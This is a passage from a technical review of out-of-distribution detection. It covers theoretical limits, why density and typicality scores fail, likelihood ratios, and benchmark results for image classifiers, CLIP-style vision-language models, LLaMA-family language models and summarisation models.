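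The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of coordinates per input grows. With ten coordinates instead of one, the same argument requires about 10¹⁵ cells and a correspondingly larger sample. A model's activations usually have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so a practical detector has to rely on the data occupying a small part of that space.

Garov and Chaudhuri also cover near-OOD inputs, for which no fixed gap exists. They assume that one of the two densities is smooth, meaning it cannot change too abruptly. If the OOD density is smooth and zero at a familiar input, it must be small nearby, so the detector can safely accept a small region around each example. The table summarises their results, all of which assume that the ID and OOD distributions do not overlap.

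| Further assumption | Learnable if the sample size can depend on the distribution? | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known size | Yes | Yes, if the spread of familiar inputs has a known limit |
| A smooth ID or OOD density, with a known limit on how fast it changes | Yes | Yes, if the spread of familiar inputs has a known limit |
| A convex familiar region (no dents or holes), in two or more dimensions | No | No |
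| A convex familiar region and an ID distribution with a density | Yes | No, even with a limit on the spread |

The result in the first row is stronger than the earlier impossibility theorem, because it holds for any H and under the weaker definition. Any finite sample leaves gaps, and OOD inputs could lie in any of them. A detector that must not miss OOD inputs therefore has to flag the gaps, which also contain most new in-distribution inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in this case. If 10% of inputs are OOD, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error of a detector that never flags anything.

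The results for gaps and smooth densities require the developer to know constants such as τ beforehand, but familiar data cannot reveal the distance to unseen inputs. The positive result for convex regions needs no such constant, but the developer must still assume that the familiar region has no dents or holes and that no OOD input falls inside it. The reply shows which assumptions would be enough, but whether they hold for a given system is an empirical question.

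### Why density is not enough

One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to estimate the density p(x) of familiar inputs and flag inputs where it is low. Generative models make this possible for images, but they can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* measured this effect with Glow, a model that converts images into simple noise by reversible steps and so gives an exact density. After training on everyday photographs, Glow needed an average of 3.46 bits per pixel value to encode new photographs of the same kind, but only 2.39 for pictures of house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, and over the 3,072 values in each image the difference is about 3,300 bits.

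The effect appeared throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it, and it also occurred in two other types of generative model. It did not occur in reverse, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to everyday photographs than to house numbers. The effect does not require a deep network either. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the pixels of everyday photographs, and flagging low likelihoods then detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.02.

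### The typical set

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) explains the paradox by the difference between density and probability. A 32 × 32 greyscale image has 1,024 pixels. If each pixel value is drawn independently from a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the joint density is highest at the centre, where every value is 0, and falls with the distance r from the centre in proportion to exp(−r²/2). For a random sample, r² is the sum of 1,024 squares that average 1 each, so r is close to 32. More than 99% of samples lie at a distance between 30 and 34 from the centre.

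The density at the centre is e⁵¹², or about 10²²², times the density at radius 32. Samples practically never fall near the centre because the region around it has so little volume. Doubling a radius multiplies the enclosed volume by 2¹⁰²⁴. If 0 stands for medium brightness, the centre is a plain grey image, which has the highest density but almost never occurs. The thin shell around radius 32 is the typical set, the inputs whose log-probability is close to the average.

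The typicality test flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. For a batch of M inputs, the score is

S = | average of −log p(x) over the batch − average of −log p(x) over the training data |

For a single input and the Gaussian above, this score is approximately |r² − 1,024| / 2, which is 0 at radius 32, 32.5 at radius 33 and 512 at the centre. Since r²/2 has a standard deviation of about 23, the centre now looks extremely unfamiliar.

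With Glow trained on everyday photographs, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, at a false positive rate of about 1%. But a hospital that must judge each scan as it arrives can't wait for ten from the same unfamiliar source. Wang and colleagues tried a single-image version with a different model trained on everyday photographs. It raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.16 to 0.69 but lowered it on celebrity faces from 0.88 to 0.77. The test also fails whenever familiar and OOD inputs have similar likelihoods. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on celebrity faces, the test scored everyday photographs as slightly more typical than new faces.

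Li and colleagues question the idea of typicality itself, arguing that it depends on a subjective choice of what to measure, such as a point's length or the average of its coordinates. In the Gaussian example, the point (1, 1, …, 1) is at radius 32, so it counts as perfectly typical under the test. But its coordinates average 1, while the average for random samples is close to 0, with a standard deviation of 1/32. By that measure the point is 32 standard deviations out, and the centre is completely ordinary.

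Zhang and colleagues make a related objection with biased coin tosses. If heads has a probability of 75%, a run of 100 heads is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads and 25 tails. The typical set contains these mixed sequences but not the run of heads. Replacing one mixed sequence with the run of heads gives a set of the same size with slightly more total probability, so small size and high probability cannot justify using the typical set as the boundary.

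They instead attribute the paradox to errors in the models' density estimates. The true distribution of everyday photographs presumably contains no house numbers, so a perfect model would give them zero density. But a small error can make OOD images more likely than familiar ones. Suppose a million familiar images are equally likely and 10,000 OOD images are impossible. A model that wrongly moves just over 1% of its probability to the OOD images, spread evenly, makes each of them more likely than any familiar image. Its average loss on familiar data rises by only about 0.01, from 13.82 to 13.83, and it still generates familiar images almost 99% of the time.

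In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found that models like Glow learn how neighbouring pixels relate. These relationships are much the same in many kinds of image, which may explain such errors. Estimation error seems the more plausible explanation for the failure on house numbers, although, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can test the assumption that the true distributions don't overlap. Under either explanation, a model that generates images well can still be poor at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

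### Density and the likelihood ratio

Better density estimates would not solve the problem wherever the distributions overlap. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar inputs from N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs from N(2, 1). Both distributions are known exactly, so there is no estimation error. Flagging low-density inputs, which here means values far from 0 in either direction, gives an AUROC of about 0.86.

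With q(x) for the density of OOD inputs, the ideal likelihood ratio from the previous section is q(x)/p(x), which here equals exp(2x − 2). It rises with x, so the detector flags only large values, and its AUROC is about 0.92. The density score is less accurate because it gives the same score to any two inputs with the same familiar density, such as −2 and 2. The likelihood ratio is about 0.002 at −2 and 7.4 at 2, and an OOD input is about 3,000 times as likely to fall near 2 as near −2.

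What the operator of a system wants to know is the probability that an input is OOD. By Bayes' rule, it is

P(OOD | x) = α q(x) / [α q(x) + (1 − α) p(x)]

If half of all inputs are OOD, this probability is 88% at x = 2 and about 0.2% at x = −2. If 1% are OOD, it is about 7% at x = 2. The familiar density p(x) is the same in all three cases, so it cannot determine the probability without q(x) and α.

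A worse model of the familiar data can therefore be a better detector. A model that wrongly puts the centre of the familiar data at −5 also ranks large values as the least familiar, and reaches an AUROC of 0.92. Zhang and colleagues found a milder case with images. They treated one copy of Glow as the true source of familiar images and briefly trained a second copy on its output. The second copy detected celebrity faces with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true source.

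Density also depends on how the developer measures the input. If card payments are spread evenly between £1 and £100, payments of £2 and £50 have the same density in pounds. On a logarithmic scale, the density at £50 is 25 times the density at £2. The ratio q(x)/p(x) is the same on both scales.

A wrong guess about q(x) can make the ratio a worse detector than density. If the OOD inputs in the first example came from N(−2, 1) instead, the detector built for N(2, 1) would rank most pairs in the wrong order, with an AUROC of about 0.08, while the density score would still reach 0.86. Likelihood ratios against a general language model and training on stand-in outliers carry this risk because both amount to a guess about q(x).

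### Systems with restricted inputs

These theorems rule out guarantees over a wide set of possible OOD distributions, but none shows that a particular detector will fail on particular inputs. A benchmark covers only a few OOD datasets, so a high score on it does not contradict the theorems. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data have helpful properties, such as gaps. Restricting the inputs that can reach a system shrinks the set of OOD distributions that matter, and sometimes makes a guarantee possible.

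An insurance form with five menus of ten options each allows only 100,000 combinations. A detector can accept the combinations that appear in the insurer's verified records and flag all others. If 20,000 combinations were legitimate and equally common, about 60,000 records would cover 95% of them. The detector would flag the remaining 5% by mistake, but it would never accept a combination outside the legitimate set.

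A hospital that accepts only chest X-rays from its own machines excludes photographs, scans of other body parts and images from unfamiliar scanners, but not a new disease that looks much like a known one. The two diseases may overlap in the model's activations even when a radiologist could tell them apart. Guaranteeing detection would require an assumption about how far apart they are, and the hospital cannot check that assumption using only its familiar scans. Tests on other diseases provide evidence about a new one only to the extent that it resembles them.

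Such restrictions give the least protection to a chatbot that accepts free text. Its users can write almost anything, and an attacker can keep rewording a request until the detector accepts it. Equipment faults and ordinary users might seldom produce the distributions constructed in the impossibility proofs, but an attacker has a reason to look for inputs that the detector scores as familiar.

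## Benchmark experiments with image classifiers and vision-language models

In a benchmark experiment, researchers choose one image dataset as in-distribution and others, which share no categories with it, as OOD. They run test images from both groups through a detector and report how well its scores separate them. In the most common version, which *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* describes, the in-distribution images come from ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and the OOD images come from iNaturalist (wild species), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures (surfaces and patterns). In these experiments, FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

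A detector's performance depends on the classifier it is used with. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models that differed only in their training. A model's classification accuracy did not reliably predict how well it detected OOD images. A hospital that replaced its classifier with a more accurate one would therefore have to test its detector again.

### Comparing an image with words

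Much recent work uses CLIP, an early kind of VLM that does not answer questions. It converts an image into a vector h and a text into a vector t, both of length 1. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet so that matching pairs get similar vectors. To build a classifier from CLIP, a developer writes a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a dog". The classifier then picks the category whose text vector is closest to the image's vector. Researchers call this method zero-shot because it needs no further training images.

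"OOD" means something different for CLIP. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as anything outside the category names that the user supplies, regardless of what was in the pretraining data. CLIP has probably seen many pictures of wolves during training, but a wolf is OOD if the list contains only "dog", "cat" and "horse". These tests therefore measure how well a detector separates listed categories from unlisted ones, not how well it detects images unlike those in the pretraining data.

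The simplest score, maximum concept matching, applies softmax to the similarities:

p_c = exp(h·t_c / τ) / Σ_j exp(h·t_j / τ), and S(x) = 1 − max p_c

The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity count, and a common value is 0.01. Suppose CLIP gives these similarities:

| Text | Photograph of a dog | Photograph of a wolf |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| "cat" | 0.24 | 0.21 |
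| "horse" | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| "wolf" (not on the list) | 0.26 | 0.29 |

With only the three listed names, both photographs get a score of 0.003. The wolf matches each name less well than the dog does, by the same amount for every name, and softmax removes that uniform difference just as it does with ordinary logits.

Negative labels address this by adding words for things that are not on the list. The score becomes the share of the total similarity that falls on the negative labels:

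S(x) = Σ_neg exp(h·t / τ) / [Σ_ID exp(h·t / τ) + Σ_neg exp(h·t / τ)]

With "wolf" as the only negative label, the dog scores 0.018 and the wolf 0.88. But the developer has to think of "wolf" in advance. NegLabel, the best-known method of this type, takes its negative labels from WordNet, a large lexical database, and keeps the words least similar to the listed names. That rule would tend to leave out "wolf" when the list contains "dog", so NegLabel should work better on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones.

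Negative labels can also cause false alarms. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, found an ImageNet picture of a triceratops that matched "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than "triceratops". In other cases no negative label is the best match, but thousands of weak matches add up. In the example above, 10,000 negative labels with a similarity of only 0.22 each would raise the dog's score to 0.77.

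Xu and colleagues attribute these errors to choosing negative labels by comparing words with words, although CLIP was trained to compare words with images. Their method, InterNeg, averages the vectors of some familiar images in each category. It keeps a word only if, for every category, the word is further from the average than the category's name is. During use, it also turns images that it confidently rejects into extra negative labels. Compared with earlier methods, InterNeg lowered FPR95 by 3.47 percentage points on the four usual OOD sets and raised AUROC by 5.5 points on near-OOD images. The extra labels may help less in practice, because a benchmark supplies far more OOD images than most services would receive.

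Another option is to learn the prompts. CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors tuned on a few labelled images per category, leaving CLIP unchanged. NegPrompt uses familiar images to learn negative prompts, each representing what a category is not. CLIPN trains a separate text encoder for prompts containing "no".

### Why the comparison works, and how wording affects it

*An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) examines which properties of CLIP-like models make these scores work. On average, a familiar image is closer to its own category's text than to any other category's. Its best match among the listed names also tends to be closer than an OOD image's. Subtracting the similarity to a general OOD prompt, such as "an unrelated object", separates the groups further. However, images from Textures lay close to ImageNet images in the model's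 vector space, and the detector separated them poorly.

The same study found that ordinary image noise had little effect on detection, but rewording the prompts often changed the results considerably. Corrupting the text hurt detection even more. In most systems the operator writes the prompts, so an attacker would need access to them to exploit this weakness. The operator still has to test different wordings, because two reasonable descriptions of the same categories can give different detection results.

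Lee and colleagues also conclude that VLM-based detection outperforms detection from images alone. Formally, they claim only that a VLM does at least as well as the worse of an image-only and a text-only detector. This is a weaker claim, because a text-only detector has almost no information about an image. Their conclusion therefore depends on their experiments, and results on harder test sets are less favourable.

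### Results on near- and far-OOD images

*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) compares nine CLIP-based methods on progressively harder tests. To make the OOD images similar to the familiar ones, it splits ImageNet's categories in half and puts closely related categories, such as Dalmatians (familiar) and Great Pyrenees dogs (OOD), on opposite sides.

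| Familiar images | OOD images | AUROC, worst to best method | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ImageNet categories | Common test sets, including iNaturalist and Textures | 0.90–0.95 | NegLabel |
| All ImageNet categories | Closely related categories from other collections | 0.60–0.83 | CLIPN |
| Half the ImageNet categories | The other half | 0.67–0.81 | NegPrompt |
| The same half, with changes in style or quality | The other half, with the same changes | 0.62–0.75 | NegPrompt |
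| 91 animal types in wildlife-camera photographs | 90 other animal types and empty frames | 0.58–0.79 | NegLabel |
| 31 types of site in satellite images | 31 other types | 0.51–0.56 | CoOp |

All nine methods score well and similarly on the common test sets, but their ranking changes on other data. NegLabel ranks first on the common sets but eighth when ImageNet is split in half, as its way of choosing words would suggest. NegPrompt ranks first on the split and last on the wildlife photographs. Every method is close to chance on the satellite images. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) likewise concludes that rankings of zero-shot detectors do not transfer between settings.

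A high AUROC on such a test shows that a detector separates two particular collections of images, but not which differences it uses. Photographs from different collections may differ in style, framing or image quality as well as subject, and a detector can exploit any of these. Splitting one collection removes most of the differences unrelated to subject, which may partly explain why the scores fall.

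A good score also does not show that the images a detector accepts are safe to classify. On the wildlife photographs, NegLabel had an AUROC of 0.79, but CLIP without extra training named only 8% of the familiar animals correctly, so most of the accepted images would still have received the wrong name. Learned prompts raised that accuracy to as much as 45%, but the method with the highest accuracy had an AUROC of only 0.66. A separate experiment is needed to test whether a detector's flags coincide with the model's errors.

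The hardest current test comes from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. An earlier project relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any category. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to examine these images using reverse image search and AI-written descriptions. They found that 655 showed something identifiable outside the 1,000 categories, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". Another 962 belonged to a listed category, and the annotators left the remaining 980 unresolved.

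These 655 images passed through the same collection process as the familiar ones, so a detector can't rely on differences between collections. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, each with 21 detectors. Even with the best detector for each classifier, FPR95 ranged from 64.4% to 80.2%. They also tested eight zero-shot VLMs, and for one of them, the best of seven scores based on category names accepted 87.0% of the images. No combination of model and detector in the study had an FPR95 below 51%.

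This test is deliberately hard. The people who first labelled ImageNet mislabelled every image in it, and more than half the images show a close relative of the category on the original label. EVA02-L, a strong classifier, had an FPR95 3.8 times as high on this test as on NINCO, an earlier near-OOD set, so with its best detector it must have accepted no more than about a fifth of NINCO's images. By comparison, *ClusterMine* (2025) reports that a large CLIP model with a score based on category names accepted 58% of NINCO's images. Developers with labelled training images may therefore do better with a trained classifier than with a zero-shot VLM, at least when the OOD images resemble the familiar ones.

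### How large VLMs handle unfamiliar objects

OODBench, a benchmark by Lin and colleagues, measures whether VLMs that answer questions in words still answer correctly on unfamiliar images, which CLIP-style tests do not show. It contains about 40,000 yes-or-no items built from everyday photographs and street scenes. Each item pairs an image with a category, and the model has to say whether the image contains it. Every pair appears in two opposite forms ("contain" and "not contain"), so a model that always says "yes" gets half of the answers right.

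To choose the OOD items, Lin and colleagues scored each pair with CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2. A scoring model marked a pair as OOD if the match was very weak or if another category matched better. Typical cases are an object in the background or one with an unusual shape. Pairs that only one scoring model marked form the simple set, and pairs that both marked form the hard set. Some of the accuracies were:

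| Model | Familiar pairs | Simple OOD pairs | Hard OOD pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 73% | 65% |
| Gemini | 91% | 72% | 64% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 93% | 69% | 66% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 92% | 72% | 58% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 85% | 65% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50%. The models also missed more objects in the hard pairs. Recall fell from 96% on familiar pairs to 71% on hard pairs for GPT-4o, and from 84% to 41% for LLaVA-NeXT. Asking a model to reason step by step did not reliably help. It raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard pairs from 64% to 73%, but cut GPT-4o's accuracy on familiar pairs from 92% to 78%.

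The models in this test are now several generations old, so newer ones may make fewer of these errors. It is also debatable whether the items are unfamiliar or merely difficult. The categories are common, and a distant, half-hidden car is hard to detect even for a model trained on millions of cars. Lin and colleagues, however, argue that training rarely focuses on such objects, and estimate that most open models' training data overlap very little with pairs of this kind.

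OODBench provides stronger evidence that detection is needed than that it works. The models had no option to flag an image, and the selection rule could not serve as a detector because it relies on existing labels that identify the objects in each picture. Without those labels, a weak match between an image and the word "bicycle" could just mean that the picture contains no bicycle.

### Errors that a better score cannot remove

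Li and colleagues asked how much of a detector's error comes from its score and how much from the underlying classifier. They took four classifiers trained on ImageNet and three OOD sets: Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, which contains categories from a larger ImageNet collection that do not overlap with the usual 1,000. For each pair of classifier and OOD set, they trained what they call an oracle, a linear classifier that learns to separate familiar from OOD images using the network's activations and labelled examples of both. They then tested it on new images of both kinds.

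Unlike a real detector, the oracle is trained on labelled examples of the OOD images it has to detect, so its performance estimates the best that any score based on those activations could do. If its AUROC is 0.90, the remaining 0.10 estimates the error that no choice of distance or threshold can remove, because the network represents some OOD images in the same way as familiar ones. This is not a strict limit, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one cannot. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate OOD images from familiar ones.

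Ordinary detectors fall short of the oracle mainly because they cannot identify which activations matter. Li and colleagues showed this by reducing the activations to their 32, 64, 128 or 256 main directions of variation before computing Mahalanobis distance. They used the OOD images to choose the best number of directions, and AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers among the four networks, the gain accounted for almost all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

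A developer cannot copy this step, because the useful directions depend on the OOD images. The directions that worked best for detecting ImageNet-OOD images made the detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses only familiar data, gave the vision transformers little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD.

Scores based on logits also did poorly. Across 14 models and the same three OOD sets, the average FPR95 was 66.5% for softmax confidence and above 60% for the energy score, the largest logit and the entropy of the probabilities. Individual results ranged from 31% to 86%, so some detectors were more useful than these averages suggest, but in most combinations the detector accepted more than half of the OOD images. When Li and colleagues compared ImageNet-OOD with only those familiar images that have several correct labels, the AUROC was about 0.6.

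Larger models reduced the error but did not eliminate it. A further comparison covered twelve models, the largest of which was a version of DINOv2, an image model pretrained on a large collection of images from the internet. For this model, the oracle still ranked more than 5% of pairs in the wrong order on ImageNet-OOD, and the best practical detector did worse.

Li and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise keyboards, porcupines and an explicit "OOD" category, with cups and skyscrapers as the "OOD" examples. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In their tests, outlier exposure reduced accuracy under covariate shift by over 10%. This matters in practice because the altered images included noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, which are likely to occur when a camera is in use.

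### The case for pretraining and known outliers

Defenders of OOD detection can accept these results and still reject the conclusion that the approach is misconceived. Foundation models learn from a much wider range of images than a classifier trained on a few categories, and Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many categories generally improves detection. Across 54 models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were usually better at detecting OOD images, although the pattern was less consistent above about 75% accuracy.

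The best models in that comparison owe some of their lead to pretraining on the larger ImageNet collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures. Their detection scores were much higher than those of equally accurate models. This overlap contaminates the test of how a detector handles new things. It is still a real advantage for someone running a system, because a model that has learned about many objects is better at recognising when one of them is not on the approved list. The advantage does not extend to things that first appear after training, such as a new disease or a new type of vehicle.

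Knowing which outliers to expect can also improve detection. On OOD images from categories closely related to ImageNet's, Noda and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.83 for CLIPN, which had extra training on negative prompts, and 0.64 for plain concept matching. In the keyboard and porcupine experiment, the "OOD" category likewise worked when the test images resembled the training outliers. A hospital that wants to catch scans of the wrong body part can collect examples of nearly every kind, but the developer of a driving system cannot collect examples of everything that might appear on a road.

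A language model can supply the list of likely outliers when the developer cannot. *Vision Also You Need* (2026), by Xu, Liu and colleagues, has a VLM propose names of things that might appear but fall outside the familiar categories. The score is an image's highest similarity to any familiar name minus a quarter of its highest similarity to any outlier name, and images with low scores count as OOD. The researchers tested it with birds, cars, food and pets as the familiar images and the four usual OOD sets. The average FPR95 was 1.4%, compared with 5.8% for concept matching, but using only the highest similarity to a familiar name, without outlier names, gave 1.6%. Almost any sensible score works when familiar and OOD images differ this much, so the test provides little evidence about the value of knowing the outliers.

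### Mislabelled test sets

Some poor results come from flaws in the test data rather than the detector. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined widely used OOD sets for ImageNet and found that many of the images contained objects from ImageNet categories, including more than half the images in some sets. If 50 of 100 "OOD" images show familiar objects, a perfect detector accepts nearly all of those 50 and gets an FPR95 of nearly 50%.

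The same researchers built NINCO as a replacement, checking each image to exclude objects from the training classes. On this clean data, many detectors performed better than earlier studies had suggested. But many combinations of detector and classifier failed on simple artificial images that should have been easy to catch.

A detector can also appear worse than chance when the supposed OOD class is in the model's training data and the detector's reference data. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the OOD class, and got an AUROC of 0.326. Both sets of data included memos, so the detector was correct to score them as familiar, but this counted as an error. After Balachandran removed memos from both the training and the reference data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. On the same documents, the AUROC for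 Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937.

This error can be detected. A linear classifier with access to the labels separated the leaked memos perfectly, because the model had learned to recognise them, while every detector without labels did badly. Balachandran used this contrast to build a test that doesn't require retraining the model. The test identified 18 of 20 deliberately contaminated benchmarks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean ones.

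The test flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of datasets, and the two sets of categories in that pair are so similar that detection is hard anyway. This type of leak therefore seems uncommon in the standard image benchmarks. The risk is greater in tests that companies and hospitals build themselves by treating one of their existing categories as OOD. Correcting the mistake does not eliminate the gap that Li and colleagues found. In 19 clean settings covering images, documents and text, a classifier with labels separated the OOD examples with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it.

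## Benchmark experiments with language models and diffusion models

Text benchmarks work like image benchmarks, but with collections of texts instead of images. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's LLaMA language models, with sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. They represented each text by the model's activations at its last token and compared four scores: Mahalanobis distance, cosine distance (which compares only the directions of activation vectors), softmax confidence and energy. They calculated the last two from the values the model gives to the first token of each category name, such as "positive".

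### Topics, requests and spam

In the far-OOD tests, the familiar texts were newsgroup posts or sentences from film reviews, and the OOD texts came from unrelated datasets, such as factual questions and image captions. Both distances reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size without fine-tuning. Softmax confidence (0.44 to 0.94) and energy (0.37 to 0.65) did worse because a model without fine-tuning often fails to produce the category names.

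The near-OOD tests took requests to a banking or travel assistant from the CLINC150 dataset and treated half of the request types as familiar and the other half as OOD. The table shows the percentage of OOD requests that a detector using cosine distance accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

| Model | Banking: AUROC | Banking: OOD accepted | Travel: AUROC | Travel: OOD accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
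| LLaMA-7B, no fine-tuning | 0.891 | 59% | 0.887 | 74% |
| LLaMA-65B, no fine-tuning | 0.956 | 20% | 0.976 | 8% |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on familiar requests | 0.964 | 15% | 0.978 | 5% |

After fine-tuning, the smallest model did about as well as the largest model without fine-tuning. Some requests were still too similar to separate, and LLaMA misclassified "what is the balance on my bills" as a question about a bank balance. Compressing the model also hurt detection. Storing the 7-billion-parameter model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 32 lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on film-review sentences from 0.991 to 0.955, so developers who compress a model should test its detector again.

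Zhang and colleagues tested their likelihood ratio between a fine-tuned model and its base model on three sets of requests to automated assistants. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the AUROC was 0.994 on ROSTD, 0.993 on SNIPS and 0.917 on CLINC150. Plain likelihood gave 0.960, 0.912 and 0.821. On CLINC150, a method by Podolskiy and colleagues that also uses category labels reached 0.982, possibly because the dataset's 150 categories make its labels more informative.

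The likelihood ratio between a fine-tuned model and its base model assumes that unfamiliar text is still ordinary language, which is not always true of spam. With a model fine-tuned only on legitimate messages, the ratio detected spam in the Enron email collection with an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.721 for plain likelihood. On text messages, the ratio did worse than plain likelihood (0.866 compared with 0.960), probably because spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters. Replacing the base model with a copy fine-tuned on spam raised the ratio's AUROC to at least 0.999 on both collections, but this requires examples of the spam to be detected.

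The results were least stable for question answering. Zhang and colleagues took Llama 2 models specialised in mathematics or law and tried to detect questions from three general collections: SQuAD (reading comprehension), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and PIQA (everyday physical know-how). They had the model answer each question, then computed the ratio for different parts of the exchange.

| Specialised model | OOD questions | AUROC, question alone | AUROC, answer alone | AUROC, answer given the question |
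|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | SQuAD | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | BoolQ | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | PIQA | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Law | SQuAD | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Law | BoolQ | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Law | PIQA | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.005 |

The ratio for the answer given the question works best for the mathematics model, but it ranks most pairs in the wrong order for the law model. The ratio for the answer alone stays above 0.5 in every row, but a developer without OOD examples could not have known that this ratio was safer.

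Li and colleagues later found failures on other shifts. They tested a BART language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy on familiar pairs was 96%. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pairs, four detectors based on logits also accepted at least 95% of pairs drawn from image captions, and between 83% and 88% of pairs adapted from a question-answering dataset. Accepting the question-answering pairs is the more serious failure because they pose a different task. Accepting the caption pairs may be harmless if the model still judges them correctly, since they pose the same task with the same three labels.

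### Attention pooling instead of averages

A language model produces one activation vector per token, while a distance score usually needs one vector per text. A common solution is to average the token vectors. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging can erase the difference between familiar and OOD texts. In its example, each text has two tokens and each token has two coordinates. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while OOD texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

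Their method uses attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend on a learned vector w. The weight of token t, with activation vector z_t, is

a_t = exp(β w·z_t) / Σ_s exp(β w·z_s)

where β controls how strongly the average favours tokens that match w. The detector takes the product of w and the weighted average, which is a single number. It computes the same number for all the reference texts pooled together, and squares the difference between the two. It repeats this for many learned vectors and adds up the results.

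Suppose w = (1, 1) and β = 1 in the example above. In a familiar text, the products w·z are 2 and −2, so the weights are about 0.98 and 0.02 and the pooled number is 1.93. The reference texts give the same number, so the distance is about zero. In an OOD text, both products are 0, so the tokens get equal weights, the pooled number is 0, and the squared difference from the reference texts is about 3.7. If β were 0, every token would get the same weight, and with as many learned vectors as coordinates, the method would reduce to ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

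Training requires only familiar texts and leaves the language model unchanged. It adjusts the vectors to reduce the distances of familiar texts, and a penalty keeps the vectors from shrinking to zero.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on a PEGASUS summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC news articles. Such models can fail obviously on unfamiliar articles. Ren and colleagues reported in 2023 that one trained on BBC articles often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". The table compares attention pooling with Mahalanobis distance on averaged vectors, both computed from the article before the model writes a summary.

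| OOD texts | AUROC, averaging | AUROC, attention pooling | OOD accepted, averaging | OOD accepted, attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.690 | 0.975 | 92% | 13% |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 0.864 | 0.985 | 64% | 6% |
| Reddit posts | 0.986 | 0.999 | 2% | 0% |
| Casual conversations | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.2% | 0% |

The gain is largest on news from other publishers, which most resembles the reference data. The perplexity of the finished summary was a poor way to detect unfamiliar articles. Its AUROC averaged 0.64 and fell below chance, to 0.42, on CNN and Daily Mail articles. An article has many acceptable summaries, so a high-perplexity summary is only weak evidence that the article is unfamiliar.

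Results on English-to-French translation were much weaker. Attention pooling was still the best method on average, but even in its better setting it accepted 70% of OOD sentences, compared with 77% for perplexity. The main experiments used fairly small models built for one task. Hofmann and colleagues also tested the method on Pythia-160M, a small general language model, but left large language models to future work.

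### The effect of fine-tuning

Findings on whether fine-tuning helps detection appear to conflict. Uppaal and colleagues (2023) found that RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, detected far-OOD texts almost perfectly without fine-tuning, and that detection got worse as fine-tuning continued. Liu and colleagues found that almost every detector improved as LLaMA's accuracy on the familiar task rose.

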